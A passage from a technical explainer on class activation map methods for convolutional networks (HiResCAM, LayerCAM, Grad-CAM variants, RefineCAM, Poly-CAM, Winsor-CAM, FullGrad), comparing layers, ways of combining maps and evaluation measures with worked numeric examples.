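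Draelos and Carin had to modify a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to get networks of this kind. They tested them on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs in which people have outlined objects from 20 classes. They first measured the distance between each map and the locations that the network had used, which are by definition the HiResCAM map. HiResCAM's distance was therefore 0 for every class, while Grad-CAM's average distance on the ResNet ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. Grad-CAM's distances measure how far it departs from the exact decomposition, but the argument for HiResCAM depends on the proof.

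More surprisingly, Grad-CAM matched the outlined objects slightly better than HiResCAM did. Draelos and Carin measured the match by intersection over union, the area that a map's region shares with the object divided by the total area that the two cover. Grad-CAM averaged 31.8% on the ResNet and 29.4% on the DenseNet, against 29.1% and 28.9% for HiResCAM. They also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps and collected five answers to each of three questions. Workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger for 16 of the 20 classes, and more focused on the object for 18.

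Draelos and Carin argue that this is no reason to prefer Grad-CAM as an explanation. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks and overlaps poorly with the train. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, which spreads the map over more of the object. This helps to outline the object, but it isn't evidence that the network used the whole object. In chest scans, Draelos and Carin found cases where Grad-CAM seemed to show a network detecting lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

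The proof applies only to the last convolutional layer, and only to the cells of its grid. The step from cells to pixels is still an assumption, which Mucsányi and colleagues call "a huge leap of trust" in the case of CAM.

At earlier layers of a ReLU network, the cells of a HiResCAM map still add up to the logit, apart from the contribution of the biases, because the network is piecewise linear. But a cell's value no longer equals the effect of removing it. Suppose a later max-pooling step takes the larger of two cells, which hold 5 and 4, and passes it to the logit with a weight of 1. The gradients are 1 and 0, so the map shows 5 and 0. Erasing the first cell would lower the logit by only 1, because max pooling would then pass on the 4.

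Maps also get noisier in layers closer to the input. Draelos and Carin point out that applying HiResCAM to the image itself gives the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, an older method whose maps are usually too noisy to distinguish between classes. HiResCAM removes the error caused by averaging, but without averaging it also no longer suppresses some of the noise.

### LayerCAM

LayerCAM is a similar rule designed for use at many depths. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, wanted finer maps for tasks such as outlining objects, where the last layer's grid is too coarse. The weight at each position is the gradient if it is positive and 0 if it is negative:

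L_c(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k max(0, ∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j)) · A_k(i, j) )

In the two-channel example, channel 2 gets a weight of 0 at the bottom right. The map is 10 at the top left and 0 at the bottom right, the same as HiResCAM's map after the ReLU.

HiResCAM and LayerCAM differ when a single cell holds evidence both for and against the class. Suppose that at one cell, channel 1 has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 1, and channel 2 has an activation of 5 and a gradient of −1. HiResCAM adds 3 and −5 to get −2, which the ReLU sets to 0. LayerCAM drops the −5 before adding, so the cell keeps a value of 3. LayerCAM therefore highlights any cell that holds some evidence for the class, even if the evidence against the class is stronger.

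This may help in finding all the pixels of a cat, because negative contributions from a few channels cannot cancel the positive ones at a cell. But the map no longer adds up to the logit, which is a fault if it is meant to explain the score. Jiang and colleagues merge maps from several layers to find and outline objects, and they tested their maps mainly on those tasks.

### Other weighting rules

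Most other CAM-type methods compute a channel's weight differently but still use one weight for the whole channel. The descriptions below largely follow Omae and Takahashi, who compare many of these weighting rules.

| Method | What determines the weight | One weight per channel? |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | The average gradient | Yes |
| Grad-CAM++ | The positive gradients, combined using higher-order derivatives | Yes |
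| XGrad-CAM | The gradients, each multiplied by the feature map's value at that cell | Yes |
| Score-CAM | The class score after the feature map masks the image | Yes |
| Ablation-CAM | The change in the class score without the channel | Yes |
| Eigen-CAM | The main pattern shared by the feature maps, regardless of class | Yes |
| HiResCAM | The gradient at each cell | No |
| LayerCAM | The positive part of the gradient at each cell | No |

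Grad-CAM++ still wrongly highlights the bottom right in the two-channel example, because it ignores the gradient of −2 and computes channel 2's weight from the three gradients of 2.

XGrad-CAM does better here. Channel 2 is 0 at the three cells where its gradient is 2, so those gradients don't affect the channel's weight, which becomes negative. But the improvement depends on channel 2 being active at only one cell. If channel 2 were also 10 at the top left, the products of activation and gradient would be 20 and −8. The weight would then be positive again, and channel 2 would count as evidence for the class at the bottom right too.

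Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM weight channels without using gradients. Score-CAM enlarges a channel's feature map, masks the image with it, runs the masked image through the network and uses the class score as the channel's weight. Ablation-CAM sets a channel to zero or to its average and measures how much the class score changes. Both methods avoid irregular gradients, but they need at least one extra forward pass for each channel, or 512 for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Score-CAM may also be poorly suited to early layers, because the mask from an edge detector hides most of the image except the edges, and the network has probably never trained on such images.

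Unlike the other methods, Eigen-CAM does not use a target class. It applies principal component analysis to the feature maps and keeps the first component, the pattern that accounts for the most variation. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map is the same whether the class of interest is "cat" or "dog". It can help find the most prominent object, but it cannot show which region supports a class. In this reference's notation, its map is M(x, l), with no class c.

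### Comparing methods at the same layer

Researchers often compare attention maps from different layers. They usually compute gradient maps at the input pixels and Grad-CAM maps at the last convolutional layer. If Grad-CAM's map looks better, the reason may be its weighting rule or the layer.

To separate the two, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, split each network into two parts:

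f(x) = f_explain(f_pre(x))

f_pre is the part of the network up to the target layer, and f_explain is the part after it. An attention map at the target layer explains only f_explain. At the last convolutional layer, f_explain is only the final classification stage. At the input, f_explain is the whole network, which is much harder to explain.

They applied eleven methods at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of VGG11 and ResNet18. Five were CAM-type methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM. Four were gradient methods usually applied to pixels: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, input times gradient (IxG) and integrated gradients (IntGrad). IntGrad averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. The other two, Occlusion and RISE, cover parts of the input and record how the output changes.

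The paper's first test, the grid pointing game, arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid. When shown each photograph alone, the network had classified it with a confidence of at least 0.99. The score for a class is the share of the map's positive values that falls on the photograph of that class. A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25. The test used 2,000 maps per method.

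At the input, the gradient methods did poorly, with positive values almost as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. Most CAM-type methods did even worse on VGG11, with median scores below 0.25. They highlighted edges in all four photographs regardless of the class, as one would expect if each channel's weight reflects the whole image.

At the last layer, IntGrad and IxG scored about as well as Grad-CAM, and Occlusion also improved considerably. Rao and colleagues concluded that the differences between some methods essentially disappear in a fair comparison. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over IntGrad and IxG had come from the layer at which each method was evaluated.

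This agreement is unsurprising on ResNet18. At a hidden layer, IxG multiplies each activation by its gradient, as HiResCAM does, and Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM matches Grad-CAM at the last layer of a network with average pooling. IntGrad gives the same products if its baseline is zero, because the gradient of a linear function doesn't change along the path. VGG11 is more informative because its fully connected layers don't guarantee this agreement.

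Some differences remained at the last layer of VGG11. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation were still very noisy. The other CAM-type methods and RISE improved somewhat but still located the class poorly in about half the cases.

The grid pointing game has a weakness that Rao and colleagues acknowledge. If two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, features of one dog may raise the network's score for the other breed. A map that highlights both dogs would then be correct but still lose points.

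Their second test, DiFull, removes this doubt. It passes each of the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classification stage. A photograph therefore cannot affect the score for any other position, so anything a map highlights outside the target photograph must be an error. To make the test harder, the bottom right photograph shows the same class as the top left one.

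LayerCAM and most gradient methods passed almost perfectly at every layer. The gradient at a disconnected photograph is zero, so any rule that multiplies by the gradient at each position gives zero there. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class at the last layer, although the disconnected one could not have had any effect.

This is the same mistake as in the two-channel example, with a gradient of 0 in place of −2. A channel that detects butterfly wings, for example, gets a positive weight because of the butterfly at the top left. That weight then applies to the whole channel, including the butterfly at the bottom right. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM also fail, which shows that replacing gradients with direct tests doesn't help if each channel still gets a single weight.

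DiFull is an artificial setting. In an ordinary network with average pooling, both butterflies would contribute to the score and highlighting both would be right, so such networks are largely safe from this error at their last layer. Rao and colleagues therefore added a milder version, DiPart, in which the convolutions run over the whole grid and only the classification stages are separate. The results were similar. These tests show that a single weight can cause the error whenever different positions have different effects.

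Methods that keep position can still produce noisy maps. IxG passed DiFull at all layers but did badly in the grid pointing game at the input and middle layers. IxG at a middle layer is essentially HiResCAM, so HiResCAM may do badly there too. LayerCAM's maps at the input were similarly weak and noisy.

Rao and colleagues found that applying a Gaussian blur to IntGrad maps computed at the input can help. On VGG11, with a blur 257 pixels wide on a 448 by 448 image, these maps beat Grad-CAM at the last layer in the grid pointing game, even though they explain the whole network. The two methods also began to succeed and fail on the same images, with the rank correlation between their scores rising from 0.34 without blurring to 0.80 with a blur 129 pixels wide. The input maps became reliable only after losing most of their resolution, which may disappoint readers who want fine detail.

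Blurring improved IxG on VGG11 but not on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, a step in ResNet18 that recentres the values in a layer around zero and so scrambles the signs of the products. When they tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation, blurring did not help either.

The extended study *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) examined attribution methods at every depth of seven networks, including much deeper ones such as ResNet152. IntGrad and IxG improved steadily from the input to the last layer. Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM were poor at almost every depth and became good only near the end, so moving Grad-CAM back by even a few layers can make its maps much worse.

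One method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), scored well at all depths. It distributes the class score backwards through the network using a chosen rule for each layer, and its results depended heavily on those rules. The best version passed back only positive contributions through most of the network, which suits a test that counts only positive values. LRP can also give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Its high scores therefore don't establish that it is the most faithful method.

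### Choosing a layer

These results suggest that maps from early layers are finer than those from late layers, but noisier and worse at separating the classes. They also explain more of the network, whereas late-layer maps explain only its end. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that some tasks need the finer detail. For example, a dermatologist may want to know whether a network used the irregular border of a mole, and a coarse map that highlights the whole mole cannot show this.

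They also compared five CAM-type methods at the shallowest stage of four networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their score, ARCC, combines three measures, and a higher score is better. The first is how much more the class probability falls when they obscure the most important pixels than when they obscure the least important ones. The second is whether the map stays similar after they mask the image with it, and the third is how little of the image the map covers.

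| Network | Grad-CAM++ | LayerCAM | Score-CAM | ShapleyCAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| ResNet18 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

ShapleyCAM bases its weights on a game-theory method for dividing credit. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Swin-Tiny is a transformer.

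LayerCAM beat Grad-CAM++ on all four networks, which fits the argument for keeping positional information at early layers. But it came first on only two of them, and part of its lead may reflect its smaller highlighted areas, which raise the score. The scores also varied widely between images, with standard deviations of around 0.3, so the method that is best on average will often not be best for a particular image. The comparison doesn't include HiResCAM. It also has no late-layer maps, so it helps with choosing a rule for a shallow layer but not with deciding whether to use a shallow layer.

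Another option is to work back from the class score to an early layer in steps. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition*, start with the network's decision and find the features in a late layer that support it. They then treat those features as new targets and look for their support in a lower layer, and so on. Each step crosses only a small part of the network. In the resulting hierarchy, an early map might explain an ear detector rather than the class "cat" directly. This can be more informative, but the user has to follow many maps instead of one.

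After choosing a layer, the user also has to decide whether to read it before or after the ReLU. The choice makes no difference to HiResCAM, because the gradient before the ReLU is zero wherever the ReLU has removed a value and unchanged everywhere else. But it can change which cells Grad-CAM highlights. Suppose every 0 in the two-channel example was −1 before the ReLU. Only one cell per channel then has a nonzero gradient, and the averages become 0.25 for channel 1 and −0.5 for channel 2. The bottom right, which Grad-CAM highlighted before, is now −2.25 and disappears from the map. The two cells where neither channel is active become slightly positive, at 0.25, because channel 2's negative value times its negative weight is positive. Two people who report "Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer" may therefore publish different maps of the same network.

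## How are maps from several layers combined into one?

Early layers tend to give fine but noisy maps, and late layers give coarse maps that separate the classes better. A combined map merges the maps of several layers into one heatmap, usually in the hope of getting both fine detail and clear class separation. The notation shortens to M(x, c) because a combined map has no single target layer.

Most methods share the same outline:

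1. Choose the layers.
2. Compute a map at each layer for the same target.
3. Upsample the maps to a common size.
4. Rescale each map to a common range, such as 0 to 1, or leave the values as they are.
5. Give each layer a weight, which may be the same for all.
6. Combine the maps position by position, by adding, averaging, taking the maximum or multiplying.
7. Rescale the result for display.

For gradient methods such as Grad-CAM, the extra maps take very little extra computation, because one backward pass produces the gradients for all the layers. Score-CAM takes much more, because it needs one forward pass per channel, and the thirteen convolutional layers of VGG-16 have 4,224 channels in total.

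Even in a plain average, the choice of layers determines how much weight each resolution gets. Seven of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers have grids of 56 by 56 or larger, and only three have the final 14 by 14 grid. Averaging all thirteen therefore gives those seven early layers 54% of the weight and the last three 23%, a split few people would choose by hand.

The upsampling method matters less for a combined map than for a single one. *Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared bilinear interpolation, the usual method, with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which enlarges each cell into a square block. Nearest-neighbour interpolation makes a single 7 by 7 map look blocky, but in a combined map the finer grids of earlier layers, up to 112 by 112 in ResNet-50, smooth over the blocks.

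### Adding, taking the maximum and multiplying

Let M_l(i, j) be the value of layer l's map at row i and column j, after upsampling. The simplest combination is the sum:

Σ_l M_l(i, j)

Adding the maps assumes that values from different layers are comparable, so that a high value in one map can make up for a low value in another. Combi-CAM (2026) uses a plain sum. Averaging the same maps would give the same final heatmap, because the mean is the sum divided by the number of layers, and rescaling removes any constant factor.

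The maximum, max_l M_l(i, j), keeps a region if it is bright in at least one map. This works well if each map highlights a different part of the object, but it also keeps the noise from every layer, because adding a layer never lowers a value.

The product, Π_l M_l(i, j), keeps a region only if it is bright in every map. This suppresses noise that appears at only one layer, but it also erases an important region if any map is zero there. If all values lie between 0 and 1, adding another layer never raises the product.

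Suppose a photograph shows a cat next to a sofa, the target is "cat", and we compare one position on the cat with one on the arm of the sofa. A late layer gives 8 on the cat and 2 on the sofa. Two early layers respond mainly to the sharp edge of the sofa. Both give 0.1 on the cat, but one gives 0.4 on the sofa and the other gives 0.3. In each pair below, the cat comes first.

| Operation | Raw maps | Each map rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Each map divided by its maximum |
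|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8.2, 2.7 | 1, 2 | 1.58, 2.25 |
| Mean | 2.73, 0.9 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.53, 0.75 |
| Maximum | 8, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Product | 0.08, 0.24 | 0, 0 | 0.083, 0.25 |

For the same network, photograph and target, the raw sum is higher for the cat than for the sofa, 8.2 to 2.7, almost entirely because of the late layer. If each map is rescaled first, the mean is higher for the sofa, 2/3 to 1/3.

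The middle column is extreme because the example has only two positions, so the lower value in each map becomes 0. A real map usually has some cells at 0 after the ReLU, and rescaling then only divides by the maximum, as in the last column, where the sofa still has the higher value.

Dividing a map by its maximum is the same as weighting its layer by 1 divided by that maximum. The late layer's weight is 0.125 and the early layers' weights are 2.5 and 3.3, so the division gives each early layer at least 20 times the weight of the late one.

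Leaving the values raw isn't neutral either, because they can differ between layers for reasons unrelated to importance. Suppose that slightly raising a whole channel changes the logit by the same total amount at two layers, one with a 7 by 7 grid and one with a 112 by 112 grid. The larger grid has 256 times as many cells, so its channel's average gradient, which is its Grad-CAM weight, is 256 times smaller.

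Rescaling removes such differences, but it also removes meaningful ones. A layer with almost no evidence for the class ends up with a map as bright as any other, as the "truck" map did earlier. A single cell can also change the result. If one cell in an early map is ten times as bright as the next brightest, rescaling reduces all the others to 0.1 or less, and the layer has little influence on the rest of the combined map.

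The product avoids much of this problem because multiplying one map by a constant multiplies the whole product by the same constant, which the final rescaling removes. In the example, the sofa's product is three times the cat's, both for the raw maps and after dividing by the maximum. But the product is still larger for the sofa, because the sofa's values are 4 and 3 times the cat's in the early maps, while the cat's value is only 4 times the sofa's in the late map.

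### What the libraries do by default

In pytorch-grad-cam, the user can pass a list of target layers instead of one. According to the package's download page, *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, the software then averages the layers' maps, which can help users who aren't sure which layer will work best.

Code derived from pytorch-grad-cam shows that the package rescales each map before averaging. One example is the Grad-CAM module in AiTLAS, another library. For each layer, the module sets negative values to 0, subtracts the minimum, divides by the maximum and enlarges the map to the size of the image. It then averages the maps over the layers and rescales the result. Hugging Face hosts a lightly modified copy of the original pytorch-grad-cam file, which follows the same order. In the example above, this default would highlight the sofa.

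The AiTLAS code divides each map by its maximum plus 10^−7, to avoid dividing by zero. This can matter if the target is the probability of a nearly certain class, because the maximum of every map may then be far below 10^−7. The code then divides every map by about 10^−7, so the result is close to a mean of the raw maps. Switching the target from a logit to a probability could therefore stop the code from equalising the layers without the user noticing.

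Rescaling before enlarging, the default, has a smaller side effect of slightly weakening isolated specks in early maps. Bilinear interpolation lowers an isolated peak more when the enlargement is small. A single bright cell drops from 1 to about 0.56 when the grid doubles in size, but only to 0.97 when it grows 32 times.

TorchCAM, a similar package, by default uses only the last convolutional layer that still has a spatial grid. If the user supplies a list of layers, the package returns a separate map for each, and the function fuse_cams merges them. The merged map has the size of the largest map in the list unless the user sets another size, according to TorchCAM's *Class activation map*. That page doesn't name the operation that merges the maps, so anyone publishing a merged map would need to check the code.

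Keeping the two steps separate lets the user see the single-layer maps before merging them. In the cat and sofa example, the user would see that the early layers' maps differ from the late layer's. The original CAM method accepts only one layer, according to TorchCAM's *Interpretability methods*.

### LayerCAM's maximum

Jiang and colleagues merge LayerCAM's maps by taking the maximum. Early maps tend to have low values, so a maximum of the raw maps would mostly reproduce the late map. They therefore stretch the early maps first:

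M̂_l(i, j) = tanh( γ M_l(i, j) / max M_l )

Here max M_l is the highest value in the map and γ is a constant. The tanh function is almost a straight line near 0 and flattens out as it approaches 1. With γ = 2, a cell at a tenth of the maximum becomes 0.20, a cell at half the maximum becomes 0.76, and the brightest cell becomes 0.96. Moderately bright cells end up close to the brightest ones, which helps fill in an object but exaggerates moderate evidence.

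Only the early layers need this scaling. *POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) used LayerCAM for comparison, taking a layer at each change of resolution and applying the recommended scaling to the first two.

In the example, stretching raises the sofa's value to 0.96 in both early maps. If the late map also runs from 0 to 1, the merged map has 1 on the cat and 0.96 on the sofa, so it highlights both almost equally. The problem may be milder with real LayerCAM maps, because an edge on the sofa that lowers the "cat" score has a negative gradient and is left out of the early maps.

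### RefineCAM's product

Domeniconi and colleagues multiply the maps instead. For a chosen layer l, their method RefineCAM computes

R_l(i, j) = Π_{l' ≥ l} M_{l'}(i, j)

The combined map for layer l is the product of the maps from layer l and every deeper layer on the user's list. For the deepest layer, the product has only one factor, so the result is the ordinary late map. Each earlier layer adds a finer map to the product. The single-layer maps can come from any CAM-type method. Domeniconi and colleagues enlarge them to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, multiply them and then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. pytorch-grad-cam now includes RefineCAM as a wrapper around its other methods.

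Domeniconi and colleagues interpret the product as a fuzzy version of the logical AND, because a pixel stays bright only if every map gives it a high value. The deep maps are included to remove the edges and textures that a shallow map picks up all over the image. However, RefineCAM cannot recover a region that the original maps left out, as the researchers acknowledge.

Multiplying several maps also shrinks the highlighted area quickly. Suppose one pixel is at the maximum in four maps and another is at half the maximum in all four. The second pixel's product is 0.5^4, or about 6%, of the first's. That is well below Selvaraju and colleagues' 15% cut-off, even though the pixel had substantial importance in all four layers.

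The geometric mean, which takes the Nth root of a product of N maps, would restore that pixel to 0.5. It puts the pixels in the same order as the product and changes only the contrast. Domeniconi and colleagues tried it, along with an operation they call the inverse exp mean:

1 / ln[ (1/N) Σ_l exp(1/M_l(i, j)) ]

The result stays close to the lowest value at each position. For two layers with values of 1 and 0.25, it is 0.30. The paper kept the plain product, which scored highest with four of the five CAM-type methods tested.

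### Poly-CAM's step-by-step refinement

Poly-CAM also multiplies maps, but it largely prevents an early layer from changing the balance between one region of the image and another. It starts with an ordinary map at the last layer, P_L, and works backwards through the chosen layers:

P_l = LNorm(CAM_l) ⊙ ↑P_{l+1}

CAM_l is the map computed at layer l alone. The arrow means bilinear upsampling to the grid of layer l, and ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication. LNorm, or local normalisation, splits the grid of layer l into blocks, one under each cell of the coarser grid, and divides every cell by the mean of its block.

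For example, suppose a block of four early cells has the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.2, so local normalisation turns them into 0.5, 2, 0.5 and 1. If the coarser map has a value of 8 there, the refined values are 4, 16, 4 and 8, and their mean is 8 again. Multiplying all four early values by a hundred would change nothing. The early layer determines how the 8 is spread within the block, and the later layers determine that the block gets an 8. (This leaves out interpolation, which blends neighbouring blocks and makes the result approximate.)

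If the cat and the sofa's arm lie in different blocks, Poly-CAM roughly preserves the late layer's ratio of 8 to 2. RefineCAM, using the same three maps, would give the sofa the higher value. Both methods multiply an early map by a late one, and their results differ here only because of the normalisation. Englebert and colleagues report that removing the normalisation has a large effect.

They also avoid gradients, which they blame for the noise in methods such as LayerCAM. Like Score-CAM, Poly-CAM masks the image with each feature map instead. It comes in three versions:

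- PCAM+ uses the class probability when only the area under the mask is visible.
- PCAM− uses the fall in the class probability when that area is hidden.
- PCAM± adds the two.

Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the whole photograph, 0.5 for the area under the mask alone, and 0.2 for the photograph with that area hidden. The channel's weight is then 0.5 in PCAM+, 0.7 in PCAM− and 1.2 in PCAM±. A channel can get a high weight in PCAM+ and a low one in PCAM−. If the photograph contains two cats, showing either one alone may be enough for a high probability, while hiding one may hardly lower it.

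Englebert and colleagues use one layer for each resolution, for a total of five layers and 1,472 channels in VGG-16. PCAM± needs two masked images per channel, so a single heatmap takes 2,944 extra forward passes. In TorchCAM's benchmark on a laptop graphics card, Score-CAM took 305 milliseconds at a single layer of ResNet-18, while Grad-CAM took 3.7.

Masks from early layers may be as unreliable here as they are for Score-CAM, but with local normalisation a badly chosen early weight can hardly move brightness to another part of the photograph, only to the wrong part of a block.

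### Finer maps from a single layer

Detail can come from enlarged copies of the photograph as well as from early layers. The method in *CAMERAS* (2021) enlarges the photograph to several sizes and reads the same layer each time. A layer with a 7 by 7 grid for a 224 by 224 image has a 14 by 14 grid for a 448 by 448 one. The method upsamples and accumulates the feature maps and gradients from each size, provided that enlarging the photograph doesn't change the network's prediction. *CAMERAS* justifies using one layer partly by citing evidence that merging layers can make maps worse.

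Augmented Grad-CAM similarly computes a low-resolution map for each transformed copy of the image and merges these maps into a sharper one, according to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026). SESS, which pytorch-grad-cam also offers, slides a window over the image at several scales and gives more weight to windows with a higher class score.

These methods avoid comparing values between layers, but they assume that the network uses the same features at every image scale. It may use different features when a cat fills twice as many pixels, even if it still outputs "cat". In that case, the merged map describes how the network processes a set of related images, much as SmoothGrad's average does.

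### FullGrad's exact decomposition

FullGrad does not choose layers at all. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), Srinivas and Fleuret split the logit into a contribution from the input and contributions from the biases of all the layers. FullGrad thereby includes the part of the logit that a HiResCAM map at an early layer leaves out:

S_c(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i + Σ_l Σ_b b · ∂S_c/∂b

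The first sum runs over the numbers in the image, and the second over every bias b in every layer l. The equation is exact for a ReLU network because, for any given image, each ReLU either lets its value through or blocks it. Every input number and every bias is therefore multiplied by a fixed series of factors on its way to the logit, and the gradient is the product of those factors.

A network with one input and one hidden value can illustrate this. Let the input be 3. The hidden layer multiplies it by 2 and adds a bias of −1, which gives 5, and the ReLU leaves this unchanged. The output layer multiplies by 0.5 and adds a bias of 1, so the logit is 3.5. The gradient of the logit with respect to the input is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the input contributes 3 × 1 = 3. The hidden bias contributes −1 × 0.5 = −0.5, and the output bias contributes 1. The three contributions add up to the logit, 3.5.

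In a convolutional layer, a channel has the same bias at every cell, but the gradient differs from cell to cell. Multiplying the bias by each cell's gradient gives one map per channel. These maps assign part of the score to the biases, which are the same for every photograph. The positions still depend on the photograph, because it determines which ReLUs let a bias through.

FullGrad's heatmap is less exact than the equation behind it. Srinivas and Fleuret take the absolute value of each map, rescale it, enlarge it and add up all the maps. In the small example, absolute values alone would change the total from 3.5 to 4.5 and hide that the hidden bias lowered the score. The heatmap therefore shows where the input and the biases had an effect, but not whether they raised or lowered the class score.

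Wall and colleagues criticise FullGrad for adding all layers uniformly, which they say lets deep layers with larger activations dominate. Rescaling should reduce these differences in size, but a layer with more channels still adds more maps. In VGG-16, the first convolutional layer contributes 64 maps and the last contributes 512.

### Winsor-CAM, step by step

Other methods calculate a separate weight for each layer. Singh, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative CAM*, call their version adaptive layer fusion. Wall and colleagues describe TAME as using attention to combine feature maps from several layers, and methods of this kind generally need extra training. Winsor-CAM takes its weights from the gradients that Grad-CAM has already computed.

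Its name comes from Winsorization, a statistical technique that replaces extreme values with less extreme ones. The user sets a percentile p between 0 and 100, and the method then works as follows:

1. Compute the Grad-CAM map of class c at every convolutional layer, including the ReLU.
2. Upsample the maps to the size of the largest grid.
3. Give each layer l a score Γ_l, which is the mean of its channel weights α_k^c, or 0 if that mean is negative. The user can choose the highest channel weight instead of the mean.
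4. Find the threshold T, the pth percentile of the positive scores, and lower every score above T to T.
5. Turn each positive score into a weight with a minimum of 0.1. Layers with a score of 0 get a weight of 0.
6. Multiply each map by its layer's weight and add them up.

Suppose four layers have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10. The 50th percentile lies halfway between 2 and 3, at 2.5, so clipping gives 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.5. With the default range of 0.1 to 1, the printed formula for step 5 is

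weight = 0.1 + 0.9 × (clipped score − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

where x_min and x_max are the lowest and highest positive scores before clipping, in this case 1 and 10. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) The weights for three values of p are as follows.

| p | Threshold | Clipped scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 1, 2, 2.5, 2.5 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.25 |
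| 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |

The final rescaling removes any constant factor, so only the ratios between the weights affect the combined map. The layer with a score of 10 has 10 times the weight of the lowest layer at p = 100, 2.5 times at p = 50, and the same weight at p = 0.

Someone implementing step 5 could easily misread the formula and take the lowest and highest scores after clipping, since the aim is a range of 0.1 to 1. At p = 50, this would give weights of 0.1, 0.7, 1 and 1. The lowest layer has 6.3% of the total weight without clipping. Clipping at p = 50 should raise this to 12.5%, but the misreading would lower it to 3.6%.

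The printed formula also fits better with Wall and colleagues' description of p as a continuous control, with low values emphasising early layers and high values late ones. Its weights move smoothly towards 0.1 each as p falls to 0, whereas in the other version a threshold just above 1 would give weights of 0.1, 1, 1 and 1, and the last three would suddenly drop to 0.1 at p = 0. Wall and colleagues have released their code, and anyone reproducing their maps should check which scores this step uses.

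Winsor-CAM's control over the layers is limited because it clips the weights but not the maps. None of the published steps rescales the single-layer maps before adding them, so a late map with high raw values can dominate even if all the weights are equal. If all three layers in the cat and sofa example have positive scores, the weights most favourable to the sofa are 0.1 for the late layer and 1 for both early layers. The total is then 1.0 on the cat and 0.9 on the sofa, so no value of p can make the sofa brighter than the cat. That is welcome here, but it would be a drawback for a dermatologist who lowers p to see the border of a mole.

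The layer score averages gradients and ignores the feature maps, so a layer can get a high score even if its map is almost empty. A layer whose average gradient is slightly negative gets a weight of 0, even if a few of its channels strongly support the class. Using the highest channel weight as the score avoids these zero weights, since nearly every layer has at least one channel with a positive weight. Wall and colleagues note that at p = 0 this version typically reduces to a plain mean of all the Grad-CAM maps.

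The percentile depends on which layers are in the list. Adding two more layers with scores of 1 to the four in the example would lower the 50th percentile from 2.5 to 1.5. Wall and colleagues used every convolutional layer in five of their six networks. In EfficientNet-B0, they kept only the depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately, because many of the network's other layers only mix or rescale channels and would have distorted the percentile.

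## Does combining layers give a better map?

Combining layers sometimes gives a better map than the last layer alone and sometimes a worse one. The result can depend on the network, the dataset, the way the maps are combined and the measure. Winsor-CAM's evaluation shows all of this, because it covered six networks and four measures and included the plain mean of all layers.

### Four ways to score a map

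Intersection over union (IoU), the overlap measure from the HiResCAM tests, compares an outlined object with an attention region, which is made up of the map's pixels above a threshold. If a cat covers 100 pixels, the region covers 80 and they share 60, the IoU is 60/(100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5. The score depends on the threshold, which Wall and colleagues set separately for each map with Otsu's method. This method picks the threshold that best separates bright pixels from dark ones. Other papers often report mIoU, the average IoU over classes.

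The distance between centres of mass needs no threshold. A map's centre of mass is the average position of its pixels, weighted by their brightness:

x = Σ_ij j · M(i, j) / Σ_ij M(i, j)

y = Σ_ij i · M(i, j) / Σ_ij M(i, j)

The score is the distance from the map's centre of mass to the centre of the outlined object, divided by the image's diagonal. On a 224 by 224 photograph, a distance of 0.07 is about 22 pixels. A noisy map can get a misleadingly good score, because specks spread evenly over the photograph have their centre of mass in the middle, where photographers tend to put the object.

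Insertion and deletion use the network's output instead of an outline. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the pixels in order, beginning with the brightest in the map. The network computes the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities, and higher is better. The area is 0.9 if the probability jumps from 0 to 1 after a tenth of the pixels are restored, and 0.5 if it jumps after half of them are.

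Deletion starts from the original photograph and blurs the pixels in the same order. With a good map, the probability should fall quickly, so a lower score is better. Both scores depend only on how the map ranks the pixels and how the network responds to partly blurred images.

### The plain mean against the last layer

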